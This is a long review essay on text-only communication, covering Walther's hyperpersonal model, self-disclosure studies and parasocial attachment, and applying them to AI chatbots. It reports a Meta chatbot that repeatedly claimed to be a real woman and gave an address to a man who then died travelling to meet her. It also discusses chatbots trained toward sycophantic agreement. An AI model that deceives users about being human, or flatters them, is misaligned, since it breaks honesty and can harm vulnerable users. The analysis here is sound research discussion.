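# Text-only communication, manipulation and parasocial attachment: from romance scams to AI chatbots

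## What a text-only channel removes, and what it adds

In a text-only channel, the partners exchange typed words and cannot hear or see each other. Email, text messages and most conversations with AI chatbots are text-only. Researchers have studied such channels since the 1970s, at first because they expected typed communication to be cold, and later because some people formed close friendships and romances through it, in some cases with a partner who did not exist.

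Robert Epstein, a research psychologist, exchanged emails for nearly four months with a computer program he took for a woman. In the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell people from computer programs. The exchange began on a dating site in 2006, according to the BBC's *Can a computer fool you into thinking it is human?*, and Epstein described it in Scientific American's *From Russia, with Love*. Ivana, as he calls her, had attractive photographs and wrote warm emails in choppy English about her mother, her friends and her feelings for him. They never spoke by phone. After two months he was uneasy because she ignored anything specific he said. In January she mentioned a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod. He looked up the weather there, found that it was 12 degrees Fahrenheit with heavy snow, and asked her about it, but she ignored the question.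 He then sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother.

Text alone may not explain the deception. Epstein attributed it partly to wishful thinking and partly to the program posing as someone with poor English, which lowers what a reader expects of its answers. The photographs also helped. Still, it is hard to see how a 2006 program could have passed as human in a phone call. How much of an attachment or a deception is due to the typed channel itself, and does the answer change when the partner is a machine?

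### Four properties under one name

Text-only communication combines at least four conditions. It removes the nonverbal information that voice, face, gesture, appearance and timing would carry. It also gives the writer time to compose, leaves a record, and can deliver words faster than anyone could speak them.

Clark and Brennan (1991) drew most of these distinctions in *Grounding in communication*, while studying how two people make sure they have understood each other. They classified media by the constraints each one imposes, and four of those constraints matter here.

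| Medium | Receiver sees sender | Receiver hears sender | A record remains | Sender can revise in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | yes | yes | no | no |
| Video call | yes | yes | no | no |
| Telephone | no | yes | no | no |
| Answering machine | no | yes | yes | no |
| Live typed chat | no | no | yes, at least the last few lines | in part |
| Email and letters | no | no | yes | yes |

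What a channel removes and what it adds can vary independently. A telephone call removes the face but leaves no record, while an answering machine keeps the voice and leaves a record. A rehearsed speech on video, which is not in Clark and Brennan's list, gives the speaker as much time as they want to compose and removes almost nothing.

Text also leaves a record, which may itself discourage lying. In a 2004 diary study, Jeffrey Hancock, Jennifer Thom-Santelli and Thompson Ritchie found that people lied most by telephone and least by email, with face-to-face talk and instant messaging in between. Ranking the media by number of cues doesn't produce that order. The researchers proposed that liars avoid media that leave evidence of their lies. The communication researcher Joseph Walther, who describes the study in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, adds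 that nobody has reconciled this with how common lies are on dating sites. Epstein did catch Ivana, though, by scrutinising her emails.

When two people converse, text is usually slower than speech. Clark and Brennan note that typing takes longer than speaking and that people use fewer words when they have to type them. They also consider reading harder than listening, except perhaps for complicated instructions or abstract arguments. Text is faster only when the words already exist or a machine produces them, because the limit is then how fast the reader can read. This may matter a good deal when an AI is making an argument, but it doesn't explain a romance conducted over four months of email.

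An experiment that compares typed chat with a phone call therefore changes several things at once, so it can't show which of them caused a difference in the results. Chatbots combine these properties differently. A language model needs no extra time to compose, and with a synthetic voice it can provide some vocal cues while its words remain as carefully composed as they are in text.

### The cold-channel view, and Walther's reply

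The first theories considered only the cues that text lacks, and they predicted that text would be a poor medium for love or influence. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie proposed social presence theory for teleconferencing in 1976. It predicted that the fewer kinds of cue a medium carries, the less warmth and involvement its users feel. Media richness theory, developed by Richard Daft and Robert Lengel in the 1980s, concerned efficiency in organisations. It rated a medium by how many kinds of cue it carries, how fast feedback comes, whether people can use natural language, and how far they can tailor a message to one person. According to the theory, more ambiguous situations need richer media. A related hypothesis was that people who lack cues to each other's status and character turn inward, become hostile and resist influence.

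Early experiments seemed to support this view. Groups that typed had trouble reaching consensus, stuck to the task and sometimes insulted each other. But media richness theory did badly when researchers tested it directly. In Walther's account, Alan Dennis and Susan Kinney gave small groups either a simple or an ambiguous task to solve by video or text. The medium changed how long the groups took, but video gave no special advantage on the ambiguous task, either in the quality of the decisions or in members' opinions of one another. The theory also combined properties that vary separately into a single idea of "richness". Email, for example, carries few kinds of cue but can be quick, informal and highly personal, so it has no single level of richness.

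Walther's own reply, social information processing theory, dates from 1992. Walther assumes that people want to form impressions and relationships whatever the medium. When voice and face are unavailable, they convey social information through the content, style and timing of their messages. Walther means mostly language, though readers often think he means emoticons. The process takes longer because each exchange carries less information without a voice and a face, but given enough time, typed relationships should reach the level of spoken ones.

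There is good evidence that people convey warmth through their wording when they can only use text. Walther, Tracy Loh and Laura Granka had pairs discuss a controversial issue, face to face or by live chat, and privately told one member of each pair to act either friendlier or less friendly. The other member then rated that person's warmth. Face to face, tone of voice affected the ratings most, followed by movement and expression, and the words made no significant difference. In chat, particular kinds of wording accounted for at least as much of the variation in ratings as the nonverbal cues had in person.

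The claim about time has weaker support, which Walther called mixed in *Group and Interpersonal Effects in International Computer-Mediated Collaboration* (1997). A pooled analysis of earlier experiments found that cold, task-bound behaviour went with short time limits, which suggests that the first researchers had mostly measured the effects of haste. But when Walther and Judee Burgoon followed groups over several meetings, expecting the typed ones to start colder and catch up, they found few differences at the start, and both kinds of group grew closer. Walther thought this was because the participants knew they would meet again. In a later experiment, whether a partnership would be long or short affected expectations about the future more among typed partners than among face-to-face ones, and those expectations affected how warmly the partners behaved. If that is right, a partner who will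 always be available has an advantage in text, and a companion chatbot fits that description better than most partners.

A dispute over method affects how to interpret every later comparison of text with voice. Nicholas Epley and Justin Kruger gave interviewers false expectations about their partners, including whether they were bright or dull, and found that these expectations faded after a voice interview but survived a typed one. However, the typed answers were transcripts of what someone had said aloud to a different interviewer, and people write differently from how they speak when they know nobody can hear them. When Walther, David DeAndrea and Stephanie Tong repeated the study with people who typed their own answers, interviewers rated the partners who typed as more intelligent than those who spoke. Experiments that keep the words the same in both media measure something different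 from experiments that let people write or talk as they normally would in each.

People also judge a channel against its alternatives. Walther and Natalya Bazarova had groups work by chat, voice, video or in person, and found no difference in how close members felt among groups with only one medium. When groups had two, members felt less close using the more limited one. So a chatbot that offers only text may feel closer than the same chatbot with a voice option that the user never uses.

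Social information processing theory predicts only that text will match face-to-face contact, given more time. In 1996, Walther added the hyperpersonal model, in which text can surpass face-to-face contact.

### Influence and attachment

Persuasion here means giving reasons that the other person could inspect, while manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. *The Strange Case of the Electronic Lover* (Van Gelder, 1985) describes someone who did both. "Joan" was a star of the typed chat channels on CompuServe, an early online network. She claimed to be a young New York neuropsychologist whom a car crash had left mute, disfigured and in a wheelchair, but she was really a male psychiatrist in his early fifties. Joan encouraged a 42-year-old woman to start college and sent her a long list of sources for her first term paper. Anyone could check that help, though the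 advice drew some of its force from the invented biography. Joan also pressed female friends for typed sex, presenting it as a natural extension of intimacy between women.

Manipulation in this sense does not require anyone to have planned the deception. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes how Thongbue Wongbandue exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died of his injuries.

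Attachment is a bond rather than a change of mind. Following attachment theory, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *How AI Companionship Develops* that it forms when people perceive a partner as safe and reliable. Emotional dependence goes further. The person relies on the partner for emotional support so heavily that losing it causes distress. Researchers measure dependence by questionnaire. Hwang and colleagues also list a related concept, withdrawal, meaning the unpleasant feelings people have when an activity stops or is suddenly reduced. Epstein was attached to Ivana, but nothing in his account suggests that he was dependent on her.

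Attachment does not require deception either. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that conversed by typed text without understanding any of it. It largely echoed parts of the user's sentences, a method that Scientific American still counted among the standard tricks four decades later. Weizenbaum recalled in a 1976 book that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it.

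### Is a bond with a chatbot parasocial?

Such bonds are usually called parasocial, a term first applied to television. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how viewers come to feel that they know a performer who has never heard of them. They named the encounter parasocial interaction and called it "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". A parasocial relationship is the bond that can outlast the programme. The Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its Word of the Year for 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) reports that the dictionary's definition covers a felt connection with an artificial intelligence.

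In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) goes through the 1956 criteria to argue that this is a mistake. She says the exchange is not one-sided, because a chatbot answers and each turn depends on the one before. The user shapes the exchange as much as the program does. Many systems adapt to their users over time, and users put in real effort. Banks answers the objection that the relationship is badly unequal by pointing out that the one between parent and child is too. She answers the objection that users merely project feelings onto a machine by saying that people do the same with their dogs, and nobody calls a dog a parasocial companion.

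Much of this rests on a thin definition of reciprocity, as any exchange in which each side's move depends on the other's. Banks concedes that the definition is minimal and defends it because it requires no assumptions about minds. But a chess program also meets it, and most people who call chatbots parasocial worry that nobody on the other side cares. Control is also more one-sided than Banks allows, because the company behind a chatbot can change the platform without asking its users. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) experienced such changes as changes to a valued relationship.

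Other researchers take positions in between. Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed the literature, found that it tends to misread the concept of parasociality, and urged colleagues to keep the concept within its original bounds. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts this warning but keeps the word "parasocial" to mark a research tradition. *Frictionless Love* (2026) reports the view that AI companions are a new form of parasociality that simulates reciprocity, while *A Responsive Present* prefers to call this a distinctive relationship-like form.

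Banks is right about the structure of the exchange, and this matters for measurement. One standard scale measures whether people sense that the other party is aware of them. A television viewer who reports this is mistaken, but a chatbot user is at least partly right, since the system does process every word. "Attachment" is the safer term because it describes the user's side and makes no claim about the other side.

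Audiences could see and hear the television performers Horton and Wohl described, and they grew attached without getting a reply. Missing visual and vocal cues therefore cannot be necessary for a one-sided bond.

### Three questions that need different evidence

An experiment can determine whether text changes how people respond to the same partner if it randomly assigns them to type or talk with that partner and measures liking, trust or change of opinion.

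Text-only communication could help a deceiver even if it does not make honest partners better liked. Joan used her supposed muteness to avoid talking by phone and her supposed disfigurement to avoid meeting anyone, excuses an honest user would not have needed.

It is unclear whether either effect carries over to AI, because most of the classic studies had a human at each end and most chatbot users know that they are typing to a machine. Language models have also weakened one reason to trust what people write about themselves. Judith Donath argued in 1999 that readers are right to distrust typed self-descriptions, since anyone can type a false age. Walther objected that text reliably conveys some qualities, because it is hard to seem articulate or funny in writing without being so. That is a fair point about people who write their own messages, but anyone can now ask a language model to write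 witty messages for them.

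## How a relationship in text can become closer than one in person

Walther proposed the hyperpersonal model in 1996 to explain how people who only type to each other can come to feel closer, and think more highly of each other, than they would have in person. He attributed this partly to the lack of nonverbal cues.

### Four parts that feed one another

The model starts with the receiver, who forms an impression of a stranger from their messages and has to fill in whatever the words leave out. If the first clues are favourable, the reader tends to fill the gaps favourably too, which is idealisation. Walther first took this idea from Martin Lea and Russell Spears's theory that people who cannot see each other but know they belong to the same group overestimate how alike they are. He later allowed for other sources of idealisation, such as a stereotype or a vague resemblance between the new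 partner and someone the reader already knows.

Writers practise selective self-presentation: they can hide their appearance and leave out the interruptions, badly timed glances and stumbles of talking in person. Text makes this easier because they can think before answering without causing an awkward silence, and can delete and rewrite. It may also free some attention for the wording, because they do not have to watch the other person, manage their own expression or ignore the rest of the room, as people do face to face.

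Walther's model also includes feedback, in which one person's impression of another leads the other to behave in ways that confirm it. He borrowed this idea from a 1977 experiment by Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid, in which men talked by telephone with women they had never met. Each man first saw a photograph of an attractive or an unattractive woman, who was not the woman on the line. The photograph changed how both the men and the women behaved. People who listened to the recordings judged the women's personalities differently depending on which picture the man had seen. Psychologists call this behavioural confirmation. The pairs spoke aloud, so this part of the model does not depend on text.

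In an invented example, Nadia and Tom count birds for the same volunteer survey in different counties, and Tom emails her about a mistake in a spreadsheet. His first draft is irritable because it is the third mistake that week, but he replaces the irritable sentence with a joke about a heron, and Nadia sees only the joke. She knows almost nothing about Tom, but he writes a little like a teacher she was fond of, and she assumes that he is funny and patient in general. She replies more warmly than she needs to and thanks him for his patience. Tom is not especially patient, but he is beginning to like Nadia, and she has called him patient, so when she asks how a formula works, he spends twenty minutes on a kind, careful explanation. Nadia now has real evidence of his patience, because her assumption led him to act patiently. Meanwhile, Tom is drawing similar conclusions about her.

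Nobody in this story lies. In a shared office, Nadia would have heard Tom sigh at the spreadsheet, and the first step would have failed. By email, each round builds on the last, and after two months they know each other mainly from the best twenty minutes of their days.

Whether such a loop keeps growing or levels off depends on how much each round adds, and the model gives no way to work that out. AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model*, an undated university summary, makes the related criticism that the theory does not specify when each part dominates or how much weight each one carries, so it is hard to derive clear predictions from it.

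### What a photograph does

If readers idealise partners because they cannot see them, seeing a photograph should make them idealise less. Walther, Slovacek and Tidwell tested this in 2001. According to *Time & Photo & Walther* (2009), a blogger's notes on their paper, they put 24 students from the United States and Britain into eight virtual work teams. Some teams worked together for a long time and others only briefly, and some teams of each kind saw photographs of their members. The students then rated one another on affection and attractiveness, and themselves on how good an impression they had made.

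Photographs helped the short-lived teams and hurt the long-lived ones. Seeing a face makes strangers with little time less uncomfortable with each other. According to Walther, a real face compares badly with the impression that partners have formed of each other over weeks of writing. Students in teams without photographs also felt they had presented themselves better, as the model predicts for senders.

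This result, which reviewers often cite as evidence of idealisation, comes from eight teams spread evenly over four conditions, or two teams per condition. Members of a team affect one another's ratings, so one charming or idle student could shift the ratings for a whole condition. Ratings of attractiveness were also inflated only when men rated women, which suggests a stereotype more than a general effect of not seeing people.

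Later evidence on adding pictures is unclear, and two reviews disagree about what one experiment found. In 2007 Marjolijn Antheunis, Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter compared face-to-face talk, text-only instant messaging, and instant messaging with visual information about the partner. Walther reports that attraction did not differ significantly between the three. Scott and Fullwood (2020), in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, count the same experiment as evidence that text enhances attraction.

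The claim that readers exaggerate their impressions has better support. In a 2001 experiment by Jeffrey Hancock and Philip Dunham, summarised by AURA Lab, people who had typed to each other formed less detailed but more extreme impressions than people who had met in person. Online daters told Nicole Ellison, Rebecca Heino and Jennifer Gibbs that they judged someone's character from spelling mistakes or the time of night a message arrived. Such judgements are often unkind. Scott and Fullwood note that language errors on dating sites lower ratings of both attractiveness and intelligence. A reader with few cues therefore reads a lot into each one, and whether the reader idealises the other person depends on what the first few cues are.

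### Can typed words correct a false impression?

Idealisation can last only if text fails to correct it, which is why Epley and Kruger's dispute with Walther's group matters for the model. Epley and Kruger found in 2005 that false expectations survived a typed interview but not a spoken one. They meant this as a criticism of email, but it supports the receiver part of the model. Walther's group argued that people who type can overcome a false expectation, which defends text as a medium but makes lasting idealisation harder to explain.

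In *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions*, Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010) objected to the use of transcribed speech as typed answers and repeated the interviews with real typing. In their first experiment, which had 57 students, 19 men each answered light questions, such as which American president they would like to meet. Each man was interviewed once over a microphone and once in live chat, by different interviewers. Each interviewer had first received one of two false profiles of the man. One showed a smartly dressed Asian-American student of physics and philosophy with excellent grades, who had come top of his high school class. The other showed a white student of hospitality management in a Metallica T-shirt, with poor grades and a football award. After the interview, the interviewers rated the man's intelligence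 from 1 to 7.

| Average rating of intelligence | "Bright" profile | "Dull" profile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | 5.50 | 4.67 | 0.83 |
| Voice | 4.88 | 4.52 | 0.36 |

As in Epley and Kruger's study, the profile still made a statistically significant difference in chat but not in voice. Walther and colleagues argue that the underlying pattern was different. In the original study, the supposedly dull partner did unusually badly in text, whereas in their own, the supposedly bright partner did unusually well and the dull one did no worse than in voice. They conclude that typing helped people look clever.

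The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The reported test compares only two of the four groups, the bright profile in chat and the dull profile in voice, which would differ even if the medium had no effect. Averaged over both profiles, the typed partners scored about 5.1 and the spoken ones about 4.7, and with 38 interviewers chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the two gaps, so the experiment doesn't show that Epley and Kruger were right either.

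A second experiment, with 48 students, used photographs of women to suggest that a partner was outgoing or reserved. The photograph affected the ratings, with no sign that its effect was larger in one medium than in the other. The order in which the women used the two media had a large, unpredicted effect, which prevented a proper test.

Walther and colleagues also mention in a note that Epley and Kruger ran one experiment in which real people typed their answers, and the outcome was the same. Transcription therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Participants could say nothing beyond the set questions and answers, and perhaps that restriction was what mattered.

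In the 2010 paper's chat interviews, the more messages the interviewee typed, the further the interviewer's rating had moved from the false profile (a correlation of 0.55 over 19 interviews). There was no such relationship in the voice interviews (0.06). This fits Walther's earlier theory, in which typed information builds up slowly until the impression is about right. It fits the hyperpersonal model much less well, because it implies that partners described as bright looked less bright the more they wrote. If text corrects a flattering error in one interview, it is unclear why it would inflate one over several months.

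One possible answer is that these interviewees had no reason to keep the error going. They were answering questions about spring break, and the profile had nothing to do with what they wanted. Tom, by contrast, knows that Nadia thinks he is patient, and he likes being seen that way. A romance scammer knows exactly what the victim hopes for. An impression may fade unless the partner works to maintain it, though the interview experiments cannot settle this.

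### Writing for someone worth impressing

The evidence about senders is more direct, because researchers can record what people do at a keyboard. In *Selective self-presentation in computer-mediated communication* (2007), Walther led college students to believe they were joining an online discussion with one of three people: a prestigious professor, a high school student in another state who was described unappealingly, or another college student known only by name. Software recorded every keystroke. Other students rated how desirable each partner would be, and separate raters judged how much affection the messages conveyed.

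The more desirable the partner, the more the students deleted, backspaced and inserted, and the messages with more editing came across as more affectionate. The time they spent composing did not vary with the partner, so they spent more of it revising when the partner was more desirable. How carefully they said they had been thinking did not vary either.

However, men who thought they were writing to a male high school student, the least desirable partner of all, edited more and wrote more warmly than men who thought they were writing to a male student or professor. Walther suggests that people who expect an unpleasant exchange sometimes try to avert it by being especially nice, which may well be true. But if extra editing for attractive partners supports the model, and extra editing for unattractive ones can also be explained, then the amount of editing is a weak test of the model. The study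 also had no spoken comparison, and because the partners did not exist, it could not show that editing makes anyone like a writer more.

In the 2010 interviews, the same people averaged about six false starts and filled pauses when they spoke, and fewer than two when they typed. Kirk Duthler compared students' emailed and voicemail requests to meet a professor, and Scott and Fullwood report that independent judges found the emailed ones more polite. Walther and several colleagues asked one member of each typing pair to make the other like or dislike them during a conversation about hamburgers. The two groups differed in how much they agreed with their partner, including about the partner's favourite hamburger. People made themselves likeable mainly by sharing the other person's opinions, and hardly at all by declaring affection.

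The remaining claims about the channel have weaker support. Walther originally attributed much of the effect to delay, because people who can answer when it suits them are under no time pressure and so have room for sociable talk. But other researchers soon found that people in live chat rooms and online games also become sociable very quickly. In one sword-fighting game, players exchanged more social and emotional remarks than remarks about the game, even during duels. Nobody had tested the time-pressure explanation by 2012, when Walther called the status of this part of the model unclear in a review. The claim that text frees up attention is plausible, but this is hard to observe, and the keystroke study did not measure it.

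### Feedback, the least tested part

Researchers did not look closely at feedback for fifteen years. The work began in 2008, when Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock asked students to answer questions about themselves as if they were extraverts or introverts. Students who posted their answers on a public blog later described themselves as more like the character they had played, while those who wrote the same kind of answers in a private document did not. Gonzales and Hancock called this change in self-description identity shift.

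In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011) had 212 students play an extravert or an introvert, either on a blog or in a private form that supposedly went to a personality-analysis program. To test the effect of a reply, they then gave half of the students a comment confirming that they came across as outgoing or shy. On the blog, the comment appeared to come from a graduate student at another university. On the form, it came from the program, which analysed nothing and just returned the verdict that matched the assigned role. All the students then rated their own personality on 11-point scales.

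With feedback, the students who had played extraverts rated themselves about one point more extraverted than those who had played introverts. Without feedback, the difference was 0.64 points in private and 0.12 on the blog. Feedback strengthened the shift, though the effects were small. The 0.12 difference fits poorly with the earlier study, in which posting to a blog appeared to be enough without any reply.

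The experiment connected two parts of the model, selective self-presentation and feedback, which was more than most earlier studies had attempted, but it left out most of the loop. The students received one scripted comment, on a performance the experimenters had ordered, from someone they had no relationship with, and neither side idealised the other. To test the whole model, researchers would have to follow real pairs over many exchanges, measure each partner's impression after every round, and see whether a flattering impression in one round leads to more flattering behaviour in the next. In 2012 Walther still listed how the parts work together as an under-researched aspect of the model.

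### When the partners finally meet

Meeting in person should make it harder to keep idealising a partner. In a talk hosted by the Oxford Internet Institute, Walther warns that the way people present themselves online may cause trouble when they finally meet. Most online daters misstate their age, weight or height, which a meeting can expose.

The experiments do not show the expected drop in liking when people who got acquainted by text later see each other. In 2019 Antheunis, Alexander Schouten and Walther had pairs get acquainted by text or video before meeting in person. Scott and Fullwood report that, after meeting, the pairs who had started in text were more socially attracted to each other than those who had started by video. Susan Sprecher had pairs talk first by text, audio, video or in person, and then again by video. Pairs who had started in text liked each other less than the other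 pairs did after the first conversation, but had caught up after the second.

Starting in text therefore led to a closer relationship after a meeting in one experiment and made no difference in the other. The dating context of the first may explain this, since people who hope to make a romantic impression have more reason to choose their words carefully. Starting in text did no lasting harm in either experiment, but the participants knew each other only briefly and had little time to build up a fantasy. These brief laboratory meetings therefore provide little evidence about the case that worries people, in which two people message every night for a year before meeting.

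Sprecher's first round is one of several findings that count against the model. Scott and Fullwood cite other get-acquainted experiments in which pairs who met in person reported more liking, closeness and enjoyment than pairs who typed. Walther can fairly answer that the model concerns relationships that last, and the photograph study is consistent with that. But the model's central claim then depends on rather few long-term studies.

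People who have never met can also learn too much about each other. Scott and Fullwood describe research in which people like someone less and feel less sure about them when other information, such as what appears on their social media page, contradicts their own account. The loop works best for two people who know each other only through their messages.

### A chatbot in the loop

Most of what follows is inference, because participants in nearly all of this research were communicating with other people or believed they were. In two of the experiments, users knew they were interacting with machines, and both of those experiments concern feedback.

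Users can still idealise a chatbot when they know it is a program. They have no hidden face to imagine, but the text doesn't show whether the program understands them, whether it cares in any sense, or whether its praise reflects a judgment, so they can assume that it does. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and still wanted privacy with it. Some generous assumptions may even be easier to make about a machine. Walther and colleagues suggest that their students may have trusted the fake personality program because a computer seemed objective.

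However, knowing that the partner is a machine strongly shapes the first impression, and readers exaggerate both good and bad impressions. Someone who thinks of chatbots as autocomplete may take every warm sentence as proof that the warmth is empty. If the findings about human partners carry over, people's opinions of the same chatbot should be more extreme in text than in richer media, with some besotted and others contemptuous. An average over all users could completely hide this split.

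Selective self-presentation changes more when the partner is a language model. Tom keeps his irritable side out of his emails, but someone will eventually see it. A language model has no offline self to discover. Its self-presentation is shaped earlier, when a company chooses a persona and trains the model partly on which replies people rate highly. Such training may favour agreement, since people like a partner who shares their opinions, as in the hamburger conversations. Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, may therefore belong under self-presentation as much as under feedback. This can work without any single user being deceived or anyone at the company intending it.

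Users also present themselves to the program, but this part of the loop may be weaker. The keystroke study suggests that people revise their messages more for someone they want to impress. If users do not care about impressing a program, they will revise less and present themselves in a less polished way. They may find this a relief, but it differs from what the model describes.

Using text makes less difference on the chatbot's side, since a language model needs no time to edit. Text still gives the user time to think. It also frees them from managing their facial expressions, as does talking aloud to a chatbot without a camera.

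The evidence concerns feedback. In the 2011 experiment, a comment from the fake program shifted students' descriptions of themselves at least as much as one from the supposed graduate student, without making them feel that they had an audience. In a 1997 study closer to sycophancy, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a game on a computer that praised them in ten of its twelve comments. Some players thought the comments depended on how they played, while others knew they were random. Both groups felt better, rated their own play more highly and were more willing to keep working with that computer than players who saw only prompts to continue. Knowing that the praise was meaningless made no difference. Neither experiment involved a conversation or measured attachment, so they show only that praise from a machine can have part of the effect the model attributes to feedback.

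A user of a flattering chatbot is in the same position as Tom in the story of the bird survey, who becomes more patient after Nadia tells him he is patient. A chatbot that confirms whatever its users say about themselves could likewise change how they see themselves, whether or not they grow fond of it. This might help a shy person, but it is more worrying for someone who has presented themselves as a persecuted genius.

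Behavioural confirmation may also run from user to machine. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a user who treats it as a devoted companion makes devoted replies more likely. The user then has fresh evidence of devotion, much as Nadia had fresh evidence of patience. This effect follows from how such systems produce text, but experiments on chatbots are needed to show how strong it is and whether it deepens attachment.

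When two people write to each other, either can interrupt the growing closeness. One might lose their temper or get bored, or they might meet and notice annoying habits that text had hidden. A chatbot does not get bored, and there is no one to meet. The closeness may still be interrupted if the chatbot contradicts itself or forgets something important, or if the company changes it overnight. But if it is built to agree, the user is usually the only one in the conversation with any reason to stop.

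## Why people tell more to a partner who cannot see them

People who write to each other can also grow close by confiding, and many researchers expected text to encourage this. They reasoned that someone whose partner cannot see them worries less about being judged and so reveals more. The partner, having learned more than they have shared, would even things up by answering with something just as personal, which psychologists call disclosure reciprocity. Both would then take the exchange as a sign that they are close, which would make it easier to confide again.

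Confiding and liking go together in any channel. *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013) cites a 1994 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller. The meta-analysis found that people like those who confide in them, confide more in people they already like, and grow fonder of someone after confiding in them. The last effect requires very little from the partner, so someone could become fond of a scammer or a chatbot mainly by confiding in one.

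Confiding also gives a manipulator information. If a man tells a new online friend that he has dreaded Sunday evenings since his divorce, the friend knows when to write and what to write about. A shameful secret can be used for blackmail. How often confiding leads to harm is harder to establish. People who reveal a lot online may also be lonelier or spend more time online, so even if they come to harm more often, confiding may not be the cause. *Online Self-Disclosure of Personal Information and Interpersonal Cybervictimization* (2026) describes findings on whether disclosure makes people victims of others online as heterogeneous, because researchers have defined and measured disclosure in different ways.

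### Does it matter whether the partner can see?

The classic evidence that people disclose more when they cannot be seen comes from Joinson (2001), *Self-disclosure in computer-mediated communication*. In the first experiment, people volunteered more about themselves when they typed than when they talked in person. In the second, everyone typed, but some pairs could also see each other over a video link, and those pairs disclosed less. Joinson proposed that people alone at a keyboard attend more to their own thoughts and feelings and less to how they appear. In the third experiment, he varied these two kinds of self-awareness separately, and people disclosed most when they were attending to their inner state and had little reason to think about how they appeared.

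In a similar study, however, adding a webcam to text chat made no detectable difference to how much people disclosed. Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Attraction*, told 81 pairs of students, each a man and a woman who had never met, to get to know each other as well as possible. Some pairs typed, some typed with a live picture of the partner, and some talked face to face. Afterwards each student rated how much the partner had told them about topics such as love, secrets and physical appearance. Both typing groups disclosed more than the pairs who talked face to face.

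Antheunis and colleagues conclude that something other than visual anonymity must explain the extra disclosure. They favour Lisa Tidwell and Joseph Walther's idea that strangers who type have to ask about things they could learn in person by watching each other. The typing pairs did ask more direct questions. But if people ask because they cannot watch, a webcam should reduce the number of questions, and it didn't. The two typing groups also had 24 minutes to talk, while the living-room pairs had only 12. This is roughly fair because typing is slow, but the extra time to think could also explain why the typing pairs disclosed more.

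The same paper explains why Walther's account of text's effect on attraction differs from Scott and Fullwood's. Text had no direct effect, but it had an indirect one, because it led to more questions and more disclosure, which were associated with more liking. The test statistics for the two indirect paths were 1.81 and 1.70, below the usual threshold of 1.96 but above the 0.97 that the researchers used, which some methodologists recommend for this test. A reviewer could therefore report either no effect or a positive one.

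Joinson and Antheunis may both be right, because they gave people different tasks. In Joinson's experiments, any personal disclosure was spontaneous. Antheunis and colleagues told their students to get acquainted, which gave them a reason to ask and answer personal questions whether or not their partner could see them. A camera probably affects disclosure more when people can easily keep quiet about themselves.

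Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of a visible face in spoken conversation. Pairs talked by videoconference, by voice alone, or by voice with an "emotibox", a shape on the screen whose colour, form and angle changed with the partner's facial expressions. People disclosed least over video, both in what they said and in what their faces showed. But they found it hardest to recognise emotions with the emotibox, and it gave them the weakest sense of being together.

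If this result is right, hiding people's faces can increase disclosure even when they speak rather than type, as on a telephone call. But hiding the face does not always work on its own. *The benign online disinhibition effect* describes an experiment that separated anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact. Total disclosure depended on the combination of all three conditions, and how much emotion people revealed depended on anonymity and invisibility together. Being unseen may therefore increase disclosure less when people write to a colleague than when they write to a stranger who does not know their name.

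### The partner's confidences matter too

Researchers often cite a 2002 experiment by Tidwell and Walther as evidence that text conversations are more intimate. In the experiment, 158 strangers got acquainted or worked on a task, either by computer or in person. Questions and self-disclosures made up a larger share of the typed conversations, and the questions were more intimate. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the deepest category of disclosure never occurred in the typed conversations and was rare in person. Tidwell and Walther also sorted disclosures crudely, counting facts as shallow and feelings as deep, although a diagnosis can be much more private than a feeling about the weather.

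Jiang and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to the same personal disclosure in text and in person. They recruited 85 students and analyzed data from 79. Each student discussed survival tips for new students with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and the two took turns giving five tips each. In half of the conversations, the partner supported two of her tips with personal stories about her parents' divorce and her problems with her weight. In the other half, she gave neutral reasons for the same tips. Some conversations of each kind took place face to face and others by instant messaging, and the partner worded the stories and reasons the same way in both.

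| Partner's reasons | Medium | How personal they seemed to the student | Share of the student's own disclosures rated more intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Typed | 5.72 | 16% |
| Personal | In person | 5.10 | 7% |
| Neutral | Typed | 2.34 | 3% |
| Neutral | In person | 2.74 | 7% |

Students who typed made more disclosures than those who talked, whatever the partner did. Their disclosures were more intimate only when she had confided in them first. When she gave only neutral reasons, their disclosures were no more intimate than those of students who talked, and possibly less so. Typing therefore seems to have strengthened the students' response to what the partner had done.

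The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the table suggests. Coders rated the intimacy of each disclosure from 1 to 5, and only 92 of the 1,072 disclosures were rated above 1, the threshold for the right-hand column. The students therefore revealed little that was intimate. The difference in how personal the partner's stories seemed, 5.72 against 5.10, is significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. The partner also followed a script, so her later disclosures could not become more intimate in response to the student's. Jiang and colleagues propose that such exchanges escalate in text because each disclosure seems more intimate than it is and draws a more intimate reply, but they could test only one round.

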